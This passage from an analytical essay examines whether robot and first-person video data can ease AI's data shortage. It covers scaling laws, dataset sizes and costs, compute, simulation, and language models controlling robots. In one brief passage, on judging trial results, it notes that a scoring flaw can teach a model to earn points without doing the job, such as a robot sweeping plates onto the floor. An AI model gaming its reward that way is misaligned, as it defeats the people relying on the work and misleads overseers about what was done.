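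A power law avoids that impossible result and fits the same range almost as well. One drawn through the first and last points of EgoScale's fitted line differs from the line by only about 3% in between. But at a million hours, it predicts an error of 0.0081, while the logarithm predicts 0.0033. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also finds power laws in models that imitate actions or predict their surroundings. The constants in these laws depend heavily on details such as the tokenizer, so a law fitted to one system may not hold for another.

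Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine is more optimistic. In BusinessGhana's report on π0.7, a later model, he says that once a model can combine skills in new ways, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data". That could happen, since one new skill can combine with many old ones. But in all the controlled experiments with published hours, each added hour of data helped less than the last.

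### What touch and force add

EgoScale and λ0 learned from video and body tracking, which record how hands move but not touch or force. Adding touch and force readings would increase the size of a recording only slightly. A typical wrist sensor measures three forces and three twisting forces. At 1,000 readings per second and 4 bytes per number, it produces 24,000 bytes per second, a small fraction of the data rate of compressed video.

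The available tests are small but mostly favourable. In 2017, Roberto Calandra and colleagues recorded more than 9,000 grasp attempts by a robot with a camera and touch sensors in its fingertips. Adding the touch readings substantially improved predictions of whether a grasp would hold. *ForceVLA* (2025) added a force sensor to a leading robot model and raised average success by about 23 percentage points on tasks such as inserting a plug, where the robot must react to contact it may not be able to see.

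In *Touch-JEPA*, the planner with touch data did much better than the one without, which suggests the same thing. But the two planners also learned from different videos, so touch may not explain the whole difference. Zheng and Xu measured how gains grow with hours of human video, but nobody appears to have done the same for the amount of touch data.

Touch sensors can also reveal a cause that a camera misses. In the example of the opaque mugs, a force sensor would measure each mug's weight, so the model could compare the two grips on only the full mugs. It would find that 10% spilled with a whole-hand grip and 30% with a fingertip grip, and so learn which grip is safer without running its own trials.

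## How many hours could be recorded, and how much of them would be new

The largest open video collection holds 13.5 million hours, and at least two companies aim to record 10 million hours of first-person video within two years. Many of these hours show the same tasks in the same places. By a rough estimate, the open collection contains between 8 billion and 1.7 trillion bits of learnable structure, compared with about 5.3 trillion bits in the usable stock of text.

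### Hours recorded and hours promised

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues built the 13.5-million-hour collection described in *LAION-BVD* (2026) from an archive of the public web. They found 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, and downloaded 80 million of the 130 million videos they tried. If the remaining links worked as often, the full list would yield about 135 million hours. Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion seconds for all online video equals about 2.8 billion hours.

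Most of this footage was not made to show how people do things. The largest categories in LAION-BVD are personal videos and blogs (22%), music (13%) and entertainment (10%).

First-person footage is much scarcer. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 public datasets, and the largest four have 10,000 hours each. The comparison does not include *Egocentric-100K*, which has 100,405 hours of factory work, or NVIDIA's Human-1M, which has 100,000 hours. O'Shei describes those 100,000 hours as a tenth of what NVIDIA holds.

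Companies are also building private collections. The biggest plan in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article about the trade in first-person footage, comes from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The article also covers Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, and Index, an app through which the robot maker Figure pays people to film their chores. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a similar platform run by the startup Memories.ai.

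Lightwheel, another data company, has released part of a dataset called EgoSuite-Open100K. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, puts the release at 100,000 hours. But Stephens, in the Hugging Face blog post *EgoSuite-Open100K*, describes only the first 10,000 hours of a planned 100,000, which matches the figure in the RoboCap comparison.

| Collection | Date of figure | Hours | Source |
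|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-BVD, ordinary web video | 2026 | 13.5 million | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Egocentric-100K | December 2025 | 100,405 | *Egocentric-100K* |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | September 2026 | 10,000 of a planned 100,000 | Stephens |
| RoboCap-10k | November 2026 | 10,000 | Hughes and colleagues |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | 100,000 released of 1 million | O’Shei |
| Mifeng, private | August 2026 | More than 1 million | 易 |
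| Memories.ai, private | November 2026 | More than 1 million, with a goal of 10 million by March 2027 | Shao |
| JD.com, planned | April 2026 | 10 million within two years | 易 |
| Figure's Index, private | October 2026 | Unknown (37.5 million videos) | 易 |

The companies reported the private figures themselves. Figure's count of 37.5 million videos is especially hard to interpret, because it would come to 625,000 hours if the videos averaged one minute and 6.25 million hours if they averaged ten.

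Estimates of the total supply depend on what counts as good data. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) estimates that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality embodied data in early 2026, and that training a general robot model would take 10 million. It reports a gap of more than 99%, but its own figures give 95%. Generalist alone reported more than half a million hours by April 2026, so Gasgoo's count must exclude a lot of the data companies train on.

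A thousand driverless taxis such as Waymo's, each on the road for ten hours a day, would also record 3.65 million hours of footage a year. Nearly all of it would show traffic, which is useful for training AI to drive but of little use for training a robot to handle a cup.

### The 100,000-year gap

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap". One person would need roughly that long to read the text a large language model trains on. At the reading speed in LeCun's lectures, 100,000 years of nonstop reading covers about 17.5 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model at the time.

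The comparison treats an hour of robot experience as equal to an hour of reading, which nobody has shown. Collecting 100,000 years of data is also easier than it sounds, because many people or robots can record at once. That is 877 million hours. JD.com plans to involve up to 600,000 people, and if each of them recorded for four hours a day, they would reach that total in a year. The company's target is 10 million hours, or about 17 hours per person.

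Goldberg, however, was concerned with data from robots, which are far fewer than people. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so they could collect data while they worked. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would need ten years to record 877 million hours.

### What an hour costs

Preparing first-person footage for training may cost more than recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour costs about 100 yuan (15 dollars) to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those rates, recording and preparing JD.com's 10 million hours would cost 6 to 8 billion yuan, or roughly a billion dollars.

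Market prices suggest that preparation often costs less than the expert said. 易 found that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which would not cover the preparation costs the expert gave. The expert may have been describing custom orders. ChinaTalk reported that some buyers specify the lighting, background and particular movements, and that their contracts may forbid the seller to offer the same footage to anyone else.

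The people who wear the cameras receive a small part of this. 易 interviewed a garment worker who got an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while she sewed. Scroll.in reports that a woman in her fifties earned 20 yuan an hour for filming her housework, six hours a day.

Recordings from robots cost more, selling for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates the labour alone at 265 to 2,244 yuan, so some Chinese suppliers may be selling at a loss. *AoE* (2026), a paper about recording with ordinary phones, puts the equipment at more than 50,000 dollars per person for teleoperation and 300 to 800 dollars for hand-held grippers. In Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI*, the roboticist Xu Huazhe says teleoperation equipment is also too bulky to move easily into people's homes.

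Buyers do not pay for every hour recorded. Yi (易) tried Mifeng's platform by filming about 30 minutes of chores such as wiping a table. The company accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan, before deducting the daily camera rental. In this single trial, it rejected up to a third of the footage. Platforms reject footage when something blocks the lens or the task is incomplete, and the final customer may then reject more.

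Even so, the brokerage Zheshang Securities forecasts that the market for first-person data will reach 102.8 billion yuan in 2030, which would pay for between 340 million and a billion hours at today's 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Zheshang assumes that demand will grow enormously and prices will fall. 易 notes that nobody has reliable figures even for the present market.

### The same rooms and the same motions

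Ten million hours could come from 600,000 people who each record for about 17 hours, or from 5,000 people who each record for a full working year. Both collections would have the same number of hours and bytes, but the first could show 120 times as many kitchens or workbenches.

The hours in RoboCap-10k are spread unevenly over tasks, even though the collection was designed for variety. Workers in 11 countries wore a hat with six cameras during paid shifts, and Hughes and colleagues used software to sort the clips into 2,000 tasks, from shaping loaves to soldering circuit boards. The 100 most common tasks make up 22% of the hours, and the 500 most common make up 53%. The top 100 therefore average about 22 hours each, while the 1,500 least common average about three. About two-thirds of the footage comes from India and the Philippines.

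The median clip lasts 17.8 seconds, so an average task appears in nearly 700 clips. Annotators had already removed idle time, walking between workstations and obstructed views, so a camera that ran all day would record more repetition.

The six cameras add to the repetition because they all show the same hands doing the same thing, though the extra views help software measure where the hands are. Each camera records at 4 megabits per second, and the whole dataset takes up about 127 terabytes, or 12.7 gigabytes per hour.

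Other collections are more lopsided. In Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a 120-hour dataset from a single region, mopping floors takes up 47% of the time, or about 56 hours. Mifeng's million hours cover just over 500 kinds of task, which averages about 2,000 hours per task, compared with five hours per task in RoboCap-10k. The two companies may divide tasks differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

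EgoScale's footage is more varied. According to EconoTimes, its 20,854 hours cover 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, an average of about two hours per scene. This variety may be one reason the robot's scores were still rising at 20,000 hours. If so, the same number of hours from a few factories would have helped less.

Shawn Shen, who runs Memories.ai, told Shao that buyers increasingly want more workplaces, tasks and camera angles, and that two people making coffee in different kitchens can provide useful variation. Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports that robot makers complain about footage from purpose-built recording centres, which they say lack the complexity of real factories. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that one video repeated until it fills 100,000 hours adds hardly any information.

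### More places or more demonstrations

Experiments that vary places and objects separately from the number of demonstrations support Li's point. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues describe the best-known ones in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They used hand-held grippers to record people doing tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse, in many rooms and with many objects. They then trained robot models on different subsets of the recordings and tested them in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data.

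Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of rooms and objects. More demonstrations in the same room with the same object helped at first, but soon made little difference. Lin and colleagues recommended using a new object in each place and recording about 50 demonstrations there. Following this plan, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time on two new tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

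Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with π0.5, a model for robots that tidy homes. The company trained versions on data from different numbers of homes and tested them in homes outside the training data. The version trained on about 100 homes did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that a robot needs data from a few dozen or a few hundred places per task, not millions. But they cover only simple tasks and a narrow range of skills. Under a power law, each new room also helps less than the last, as each new hour does, though adding rooms keeps improving performance for longer than adding hours.

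Some repetition is still useful. More demonstrations in the same place keep helping a model until it has dozens of them, and a difficult skill such as soldering may need many more. A second hour of soldering may therefore be more useful than a first hour in another kitchen.

### Removing near-duplicates

Developers can discard some of the repetition before training, most simply by looking for exact copies. Hughes and colleagues did this by comparing the clips' files, content and recording details. This method catches a clip uploaded twice, but not repeated footage of a worker sewing the same seam 200 times, because each repetition produces a different file.

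SemDeDup, a method Amro Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, also finds items that are similar but not identical. An existing model converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its content. A program then groups similar lists and, where two are almost the same, keeps only one of the images. Abbas and colleagues removed half of a large collection of web images this way, and a model trained on the rest performed almost as well as one trained on the whole collection. NVIDIA used a similar method on the video for its Cosmos models and removed about 30% of the clips.

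Another approach is to discard footage where nothing happens. Hochlehnert and colleagues cut 2.4 million videos from their collection into scenes and dropped the scenes with no meaningful movement, along with very short and very long videos, which left 168,000 hours. At the same rate, the full 13.5 million hours would shrink to about 5.6 million. The long videos they left out could be as informative as the rest, so the 5.6 million hours are not an estimate of how much footage is useful.

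How much a developer should remove depends on what the model needs to learn. Two clips of a hand tightening a screw may look nearly identical even though the thread strips in one. A program that keeps only one clip could discard the failure, which is rarer and more instructive.

### From 13.5 million hours to bits

The epiplexity formula and the figures for LAION-BVD together give a rough estimate of how much structure the collection contains. The calculation below uses published constants, but its results do not appear in any of the papers.

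The 13.5 million hours equal 48.6 billion seconds. Half of the videos have a resolution of at least 1,280 by 720 pixels. At that resolution and 30 frames per second, the uncompressed footage would take up about 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes). Compressed to 4 megabits per second, the rate of one RoboCap camera, it would take up 24 petabytes. Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens of text would take up 1.2 petabytes at four bytes each, so even the compressed video would be 20 times as large.

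The table uses Epoch AI's low token rate, the rate in Henighan's video study, and the high rate that follows from NVIDIA's Cosmos figures. For each rate, it gives the structure according to two of Henighan's fits. The first is for video, with Finzi's correction for small models. The second is for 64-by-64-pixel still pictures, which also uses 256 codes per picture.

| Tokens per second | Tokens in 13.5 million hours | Structure, video fit | Structure, still-image fit |
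|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.1 trillion | 8 billion bits | 14 billion bits |
| 8,000 | 390 trillion | 40 billion bits | 380 billion bits |
| 125,000 | 6,100 trillion | 87 billion bits | 1,700 billion bits |

For 300 trillion tokens of text, the same formula gives about 5.3 trillion bits of structure, or 660 gigabytes. At Henighan's rate, the video fit gives 5 gigabytes for the whole video collection. So the video takes up 20 times as many bytes as the text but has less than a hundredth of the structure, or about a fourteenth with the still-image fit.

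The text estimate is somewhat high because it counts repeated passes over the same text. If only 100 trillion of the tokens are distinct, it falls to 2,400 billion bits, which is still more than any of the video estimates.

The token rate matters most. Going from 22 to 125,000 tokens per second multiplies the estimated structure in the same footage by 11 with the video fit and by about 120 with the still-image fit. Much of this range comes from an error in the method rather than uncertainty about the video. At 22 tokens per second, each token covers far more of the scene, so a model would learn from it at a different speed. Henighan's constants apply only to Henighan's tokenizer, so the middle row is the most defensible.

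In that row, the choice of fit matters most, changing the result more than ninefold. The still-image fit's estimate is probably too high, because it treats all 31 frames in a second as unrelated photographs. If only one frame per second counts as a new picture, the estimate falls from 380 billion bits to 56 billion, close to the 40 billion from the video fit. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the video fit would give about 440 billion bits without the correction for small models.

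Repetition reduces these estimates less than proportionally, because the formula already assumes that most of the structure comes early. If nine-tenths of the footage repeated the rest, the estimated structure would fall by 48% with the video fit and by 72% with the still-image fit.

Epoch AI's figure of 2.8 billion hours of online video is about 200 times the size of LAION-BVD. At Henighan's rate, the video fit gives 180 billion bits for all of it, about a thirtieth of the estimate for text. The still-image fit gives 7,300 billion bits, more than the estimate for text. Whether all online video could match the text therefore depends on which of these two uncertain fits is more accurate.

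JD.com's planned 10 million hours would contain about 37 billion bits according to the video fit, or 19 billion if only a tenth of the footage were distinct. These numbers leave out what a model could learn from the accompanying hand positions, which provide much of such footage's value for robots.

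## Which limits remain when recordings are plentiful

Even if sensor data were free and ready for training, developers would still need computing power to train on it, and robots would still have to try things in real time and see whether they worked. Physical recordings might also matter little outside robotics, because recent progress in areas such as programming has come mostly from better algorithms, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

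### The computing bill for video

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic it takes to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters, the ones each token passes through, and D is the number of tokens. For every token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and in about four more operations to work out the correction.

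Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and the 13.5 million hours of LAION-BVD. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, the rate in Tong's experiments, the collection comes to 12.4 trillion tokens, and one pass through it takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.24 × 10¹³ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The same pass takes 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at 30,375 tokens per second of video, the rate of NVIDIA's tokenizer on high-definition video. This figure is probably too high, because many of the videos have a lower resolution. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate of how much video is online.

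| Footage | At 256 tokens per second | At 30,375 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-BVD, 13.5 million hours | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| All online video, 2.8 billion hours | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOPs |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. One pass through LAION-BVD would take 1.5% of that at the low rate and nearly twice as much at the high rate. All online video at the high rate would take about 370 times as much.

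Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would become 370 times larger in under four years. But part of the growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the 370-fold increase would take closer to five years. It would take more than six if training runs grew only as fast as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grows 2.5-fold a year.

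Developers also have to weigh video against other uses of the same computing. At Henighan's rate of 8,000 tokens per second, training on LAION-BVD would take 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the dataset would contain 40 billion bits of learnable structure by the video fit, or 380 billion by the still-image fit. Training on the usable stock of text would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the text would contain about 5,300 billion bits. Text therefore has about 18 to 170 times as much learnable structure per FLOP. These ratios are as uncertain as the fits used to calculate them, but they are a good reason for a developer who wants general structure to use up the text first.

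Better methods could reduce the compute needed. LeVJEPA learned more about objects from a random 5% of each clip's patches than from all of them, which would cut the number of tokens twentyfold. V-JEPA 2's encoders have at most 2 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the number assumed here. But the formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which rises steeply with the length of a clip. One minute of film at the high rate is 1.8 million tokens.

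### Trials at the speed of the world

A developer can copy a recording in seconds, but has to have a robot try a new grip to learn whether it works. "You cannot duplicate wall-clock time the way you duplicate bits," Wu writes in *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose*, a blog post on the gap between text and robot data.

As a robot improves, examples of its failures take longer to collect. Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds to pick up a glass and drops one in 10,000. Working day and night, it makes 2,880 attempts a day and drops a glass every three or four days. Collecting 1,000 drops to learn from would take one robot nine and a half years, or a hundred robots five weeks. If the robots improved until they dropped one glass in a million, a hundred of them would need nine and a half years to collect the same number.

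Testing is slow for the same reason. To be 95% confident that a robot drops fewer than one glass in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts in a row without a drop, which takes one robot ten days. Showing that it drops fewer than one in a million takes almost three years. The developer has to restart the count after each change to the model.

Adding robots shortens the wait for data but cannot speed up a single slow outcome. A robot that glues a chair leg must wait a month to learn whether the joint holds for a month. Ordinary video helps somewhat because it includes many dropped glasses. But it shows human hands dropping them, and the robot needs to learn which of its own movements make a glass slip.

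### Judging what happened

A robot can learn from a trial only if a person or an automated system judges the result. Physical results are often hard to judge automatically, and labelling errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and a model that labels the videos identifies every success but also labels 5% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, it would label 20 real successes and 49 failures as successes, so about 70% of the attempts that the robot learns to repeat would be failures.

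Developers have this problem even in software, where a program can often check the answer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own way of scoring the model's work. A scoring flaw in just one environment can teach a model to earn points without doing the job. Similarly, a robot that earns points for an empty table could learn to sweep the plates onto the floor.

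Successful trials can also be expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs 115 dollars in model usage. At that rate, 1,000 successes would take one robot 500 hours and cost 115,000 dollars, not counting the people who reset the scene. Having a person control the robot avoids most of the failed attempts, but as Potter understands it, only a fraction of those recordings are useful for training.

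### What simulation can replace

A simulated robot has neither problem. Thousands of copies can practise at once, faster than real time, and the program stores the exact position of every object. The simulation can also make rare events common, for instance by making every second glass slip.

The best-known example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to turn a Rubik's cube. The hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation, while the program varied properties such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers so the model could not rely on any one version of physics. Even after this training, the real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest. An ordinary algorithm chose the turns, so the failures came from handling the cube.

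The differences between simulation and reality matter most when objects touch. A simulator can accurately calculate the path of a falling box, but the behavior of wet cloth, worn rubber or a half-stuck drawer depends on details that somebody has to measure or guess. A simulator can also produce many examples of a rare event, but only if a programmer has thought of it first. Simulation replaces a lot of real-world time with computing, but developers still need real trials to find out what the simulator gets wrong.

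### How computing creates something to learn

It may seem odd that a simulator, which is only a program, can teach a model anything that was not in the program already. In one sense it can't. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and f is any fixed procedure, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. Running a procedure can add no more information than it takes to describe the procedure.

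Finzi and colleagues point out how badly the formula fits AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It started with the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, but no human games. After playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, it was stronger than any human player. According to the formula, its trained network contains hardly more information than the rules and the algorithm, yet the network takes up megabytes and contains openings and strategies that experts have studied.

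The puzzle disappears once we account for real learners' limited computing power. They can't work out every consequence of the rules, so the results of a long calculation are new to them. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out all of those consequences and would learn nothing new from a played game.

The cellular automata are a small example of this. There are 256 rules of this type, so specifying one takes 8 bits, and the starting rows were random. Any structure in the results therefore had to come from applying the rule 48 times. The models had much to learn only from rule 54, because rule 15 was too simple and rule 30 looked like noise. All three took the same amount of computing, so using more computing to make synthetic data does not guarantee that the data contains anything to learn.

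Finzi and colleagues conclude from this that an easily reversed process, like rule 15, adds little learnable information, because a learner can undo it with a short program. But being hard to reverse is not enough, since rule 30 also adds little and is probably hard to reverse.

They also found that hiding part of the input can make data more instructive. They compare this to a detective story, whose author may pick the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work backwards from the clues. In one experiment, models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. Models had to learn more structure as more cells were hidden, but the computing they needed grew exponentially. Video may pose a similar task, because a film shows what happened but a model has to infer the weights and forces behind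 it.

AlphaZero had two advantages that a household robot lacks. The rules of chess are exact and complete, and a program can tell who has won. Mathematics with a proof checker and code with good tests come close to having both. Computation can work out the consequences of the physics in a kitchen simulator, but it cannot determine how slippery a particular brand of dish soap is.

### Whether physical and abstract skills help each other

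Nobody appears to have published a test of whether robot recordings make a model better at mathematics, programming or research. The closest evidence is Tong's experiment, in which half a million hours of video hardly changed how well a model predicted text.

Wu argues, much as Fridman did in objecting to LeCun, that physical data will probably add little because people have already summarized physical events in words. A model that reads about a cup falling and shattering does not have to work out what happened from thousands of frames. Physical data could still help where little has been written, such as in judging whether a machine part can be assembled by hand or why an experiment keeps failing at the bench. Even so, a model used in chemistry would probably gain more from an experiment's results than from video of the chemist's hands.

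The evidence for transfer in the other direction is much better. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

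The models did well when the hard part was working out what to do and badly when it was grasping awkward objects. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the models had learned mostly from text, code and pictures.

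Tests on real robots also provide some support. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the earlier GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was impressive. One painting is only a demonstration, but Playground's ranking, which combines many robot tests, now places language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots.

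It is less clear that these skills came from general training. Language models control robots by writing code, and Playground found that, across 21 models, those that coded better usually controlled robots better (rank correlation 0.81). But the newest leaders do much better than their coding ability would predict. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above the trend, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of beating a rival by nine. Playground suggests that developers may have started fine-tuning their models for robots, though public results cannot confirm this. If so, some of what looks like transfer from language is learning from robot data. Other new models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, stay close to the trend, so general skill still seems to explain much of their performance.

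### Whether the text limit binds

AI progress has sped up since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If a shortage of text were holding AI back, progress should have slowed by now, or at least depended on new kinds of recordings.

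OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that large-scale reinforcement learning may explain these speedups. On this reading, the two companies got the same one-time boost from it, about a year apart.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is the most detailed account from inside a leading developer. It gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, meaning their error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. As 机器之心 reports, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored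 127, 142.5 and 149 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. Models can evidently become much more capable without getting better at predicting text, so the supply of text matters less.

The loss has since fallen as well, to 0.250 for a Claude model from April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. Under Hoffmann's formula, the loss would level off if a developer had run out of data. The reason it kept falling is unclear from these figures, because cleaner text, synthetic text and better model designs can all lower it. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years.

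He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). That allows a rough check on the text limit. By the formula for training compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters could process at most 167 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ FLOPs, a little over half of Epoch AI's estimated stock of 300 trillion. A larger model could process even fewer. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but unless these are quite small, none of them can have trained on the whole usable stock.

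Better data still mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every combination. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score twelvefold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. This need not contradict Kaplan, because researchers often count better data as algorithmic progress. The data gains came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and Patel and Han warn that nobody can keep filtering a fixed stock forever. They ask whether synthetic data can provide further gains but did not test this. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

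OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers agree on limits to how low the pretraining loss may go. Kaplan objects that developers would respond by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller models. They would probably do the same if text ran short, since a shortage would restrict pretraining in a similar way.

Computing power would then be the scarcer input. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all depend on it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, so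 doubling compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but the model reflects the fact that good ideas are of little use without the compute to test them.

### Three forecasts

The most optimistic forecast is that embodied AI will never run short of data. The Hugging Face post makes this forecast outright, and Tong and colleagues lean towards it when they call the visual world an endless stream. Sergey Levine is also optimistic, expecting robot skills to grow faster than the data. If they are right, robot scores should keep rising by similar amounts each time the data doubles, well beyond the 400,000 hours used for GR00T 2, and adding video to a large language model should eventually improve its reasoning. Robot scores have risen this way so far, but nobody has shown that adding video improves reasoning.

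Wu expects the shortage to shift to actions, intentions and usable supervision, which he considers scarce even though pixels are plentiful. Ken Goldberg's plan to sell useful robots first and collect data from them later rests on a similar judgement. If Wu is right, progress in robotics will depend more on computing and on trials whose results are judged than on hours of video. He acknowledges that he could be wrong if models learn stable physics from unlabelled video, because they may then need fewer recorded actions. V-JEPA 2, which used 62 hours of robot data, is a modest step in that direction.

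The remaining possibility is that physical recordings matter for robots but hardly at all for the rest of AI. None of these researchers says this outright, but Kaplan's account of recent progress fits it well, and Patel and Han look to synthetic data rather than cameras to get past the shortage of text. Zheng and Meister, who think people keep very little of what their eyes take in, reach a similar view from neuroscience. David Silver and Richard Sutton's call for AI to learn from experience is also compatible with it, since an agent can learn from experience without a body by writing a program and running the tests.

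Language models may reduce how much physical data robots need. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 continues for another year, the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the average pace of the previous two years, it would complete about a quarter. The slower projection has more evidence behind it, because the faster one is based on less than three months of progress, most of which came from two models released eight days apart.
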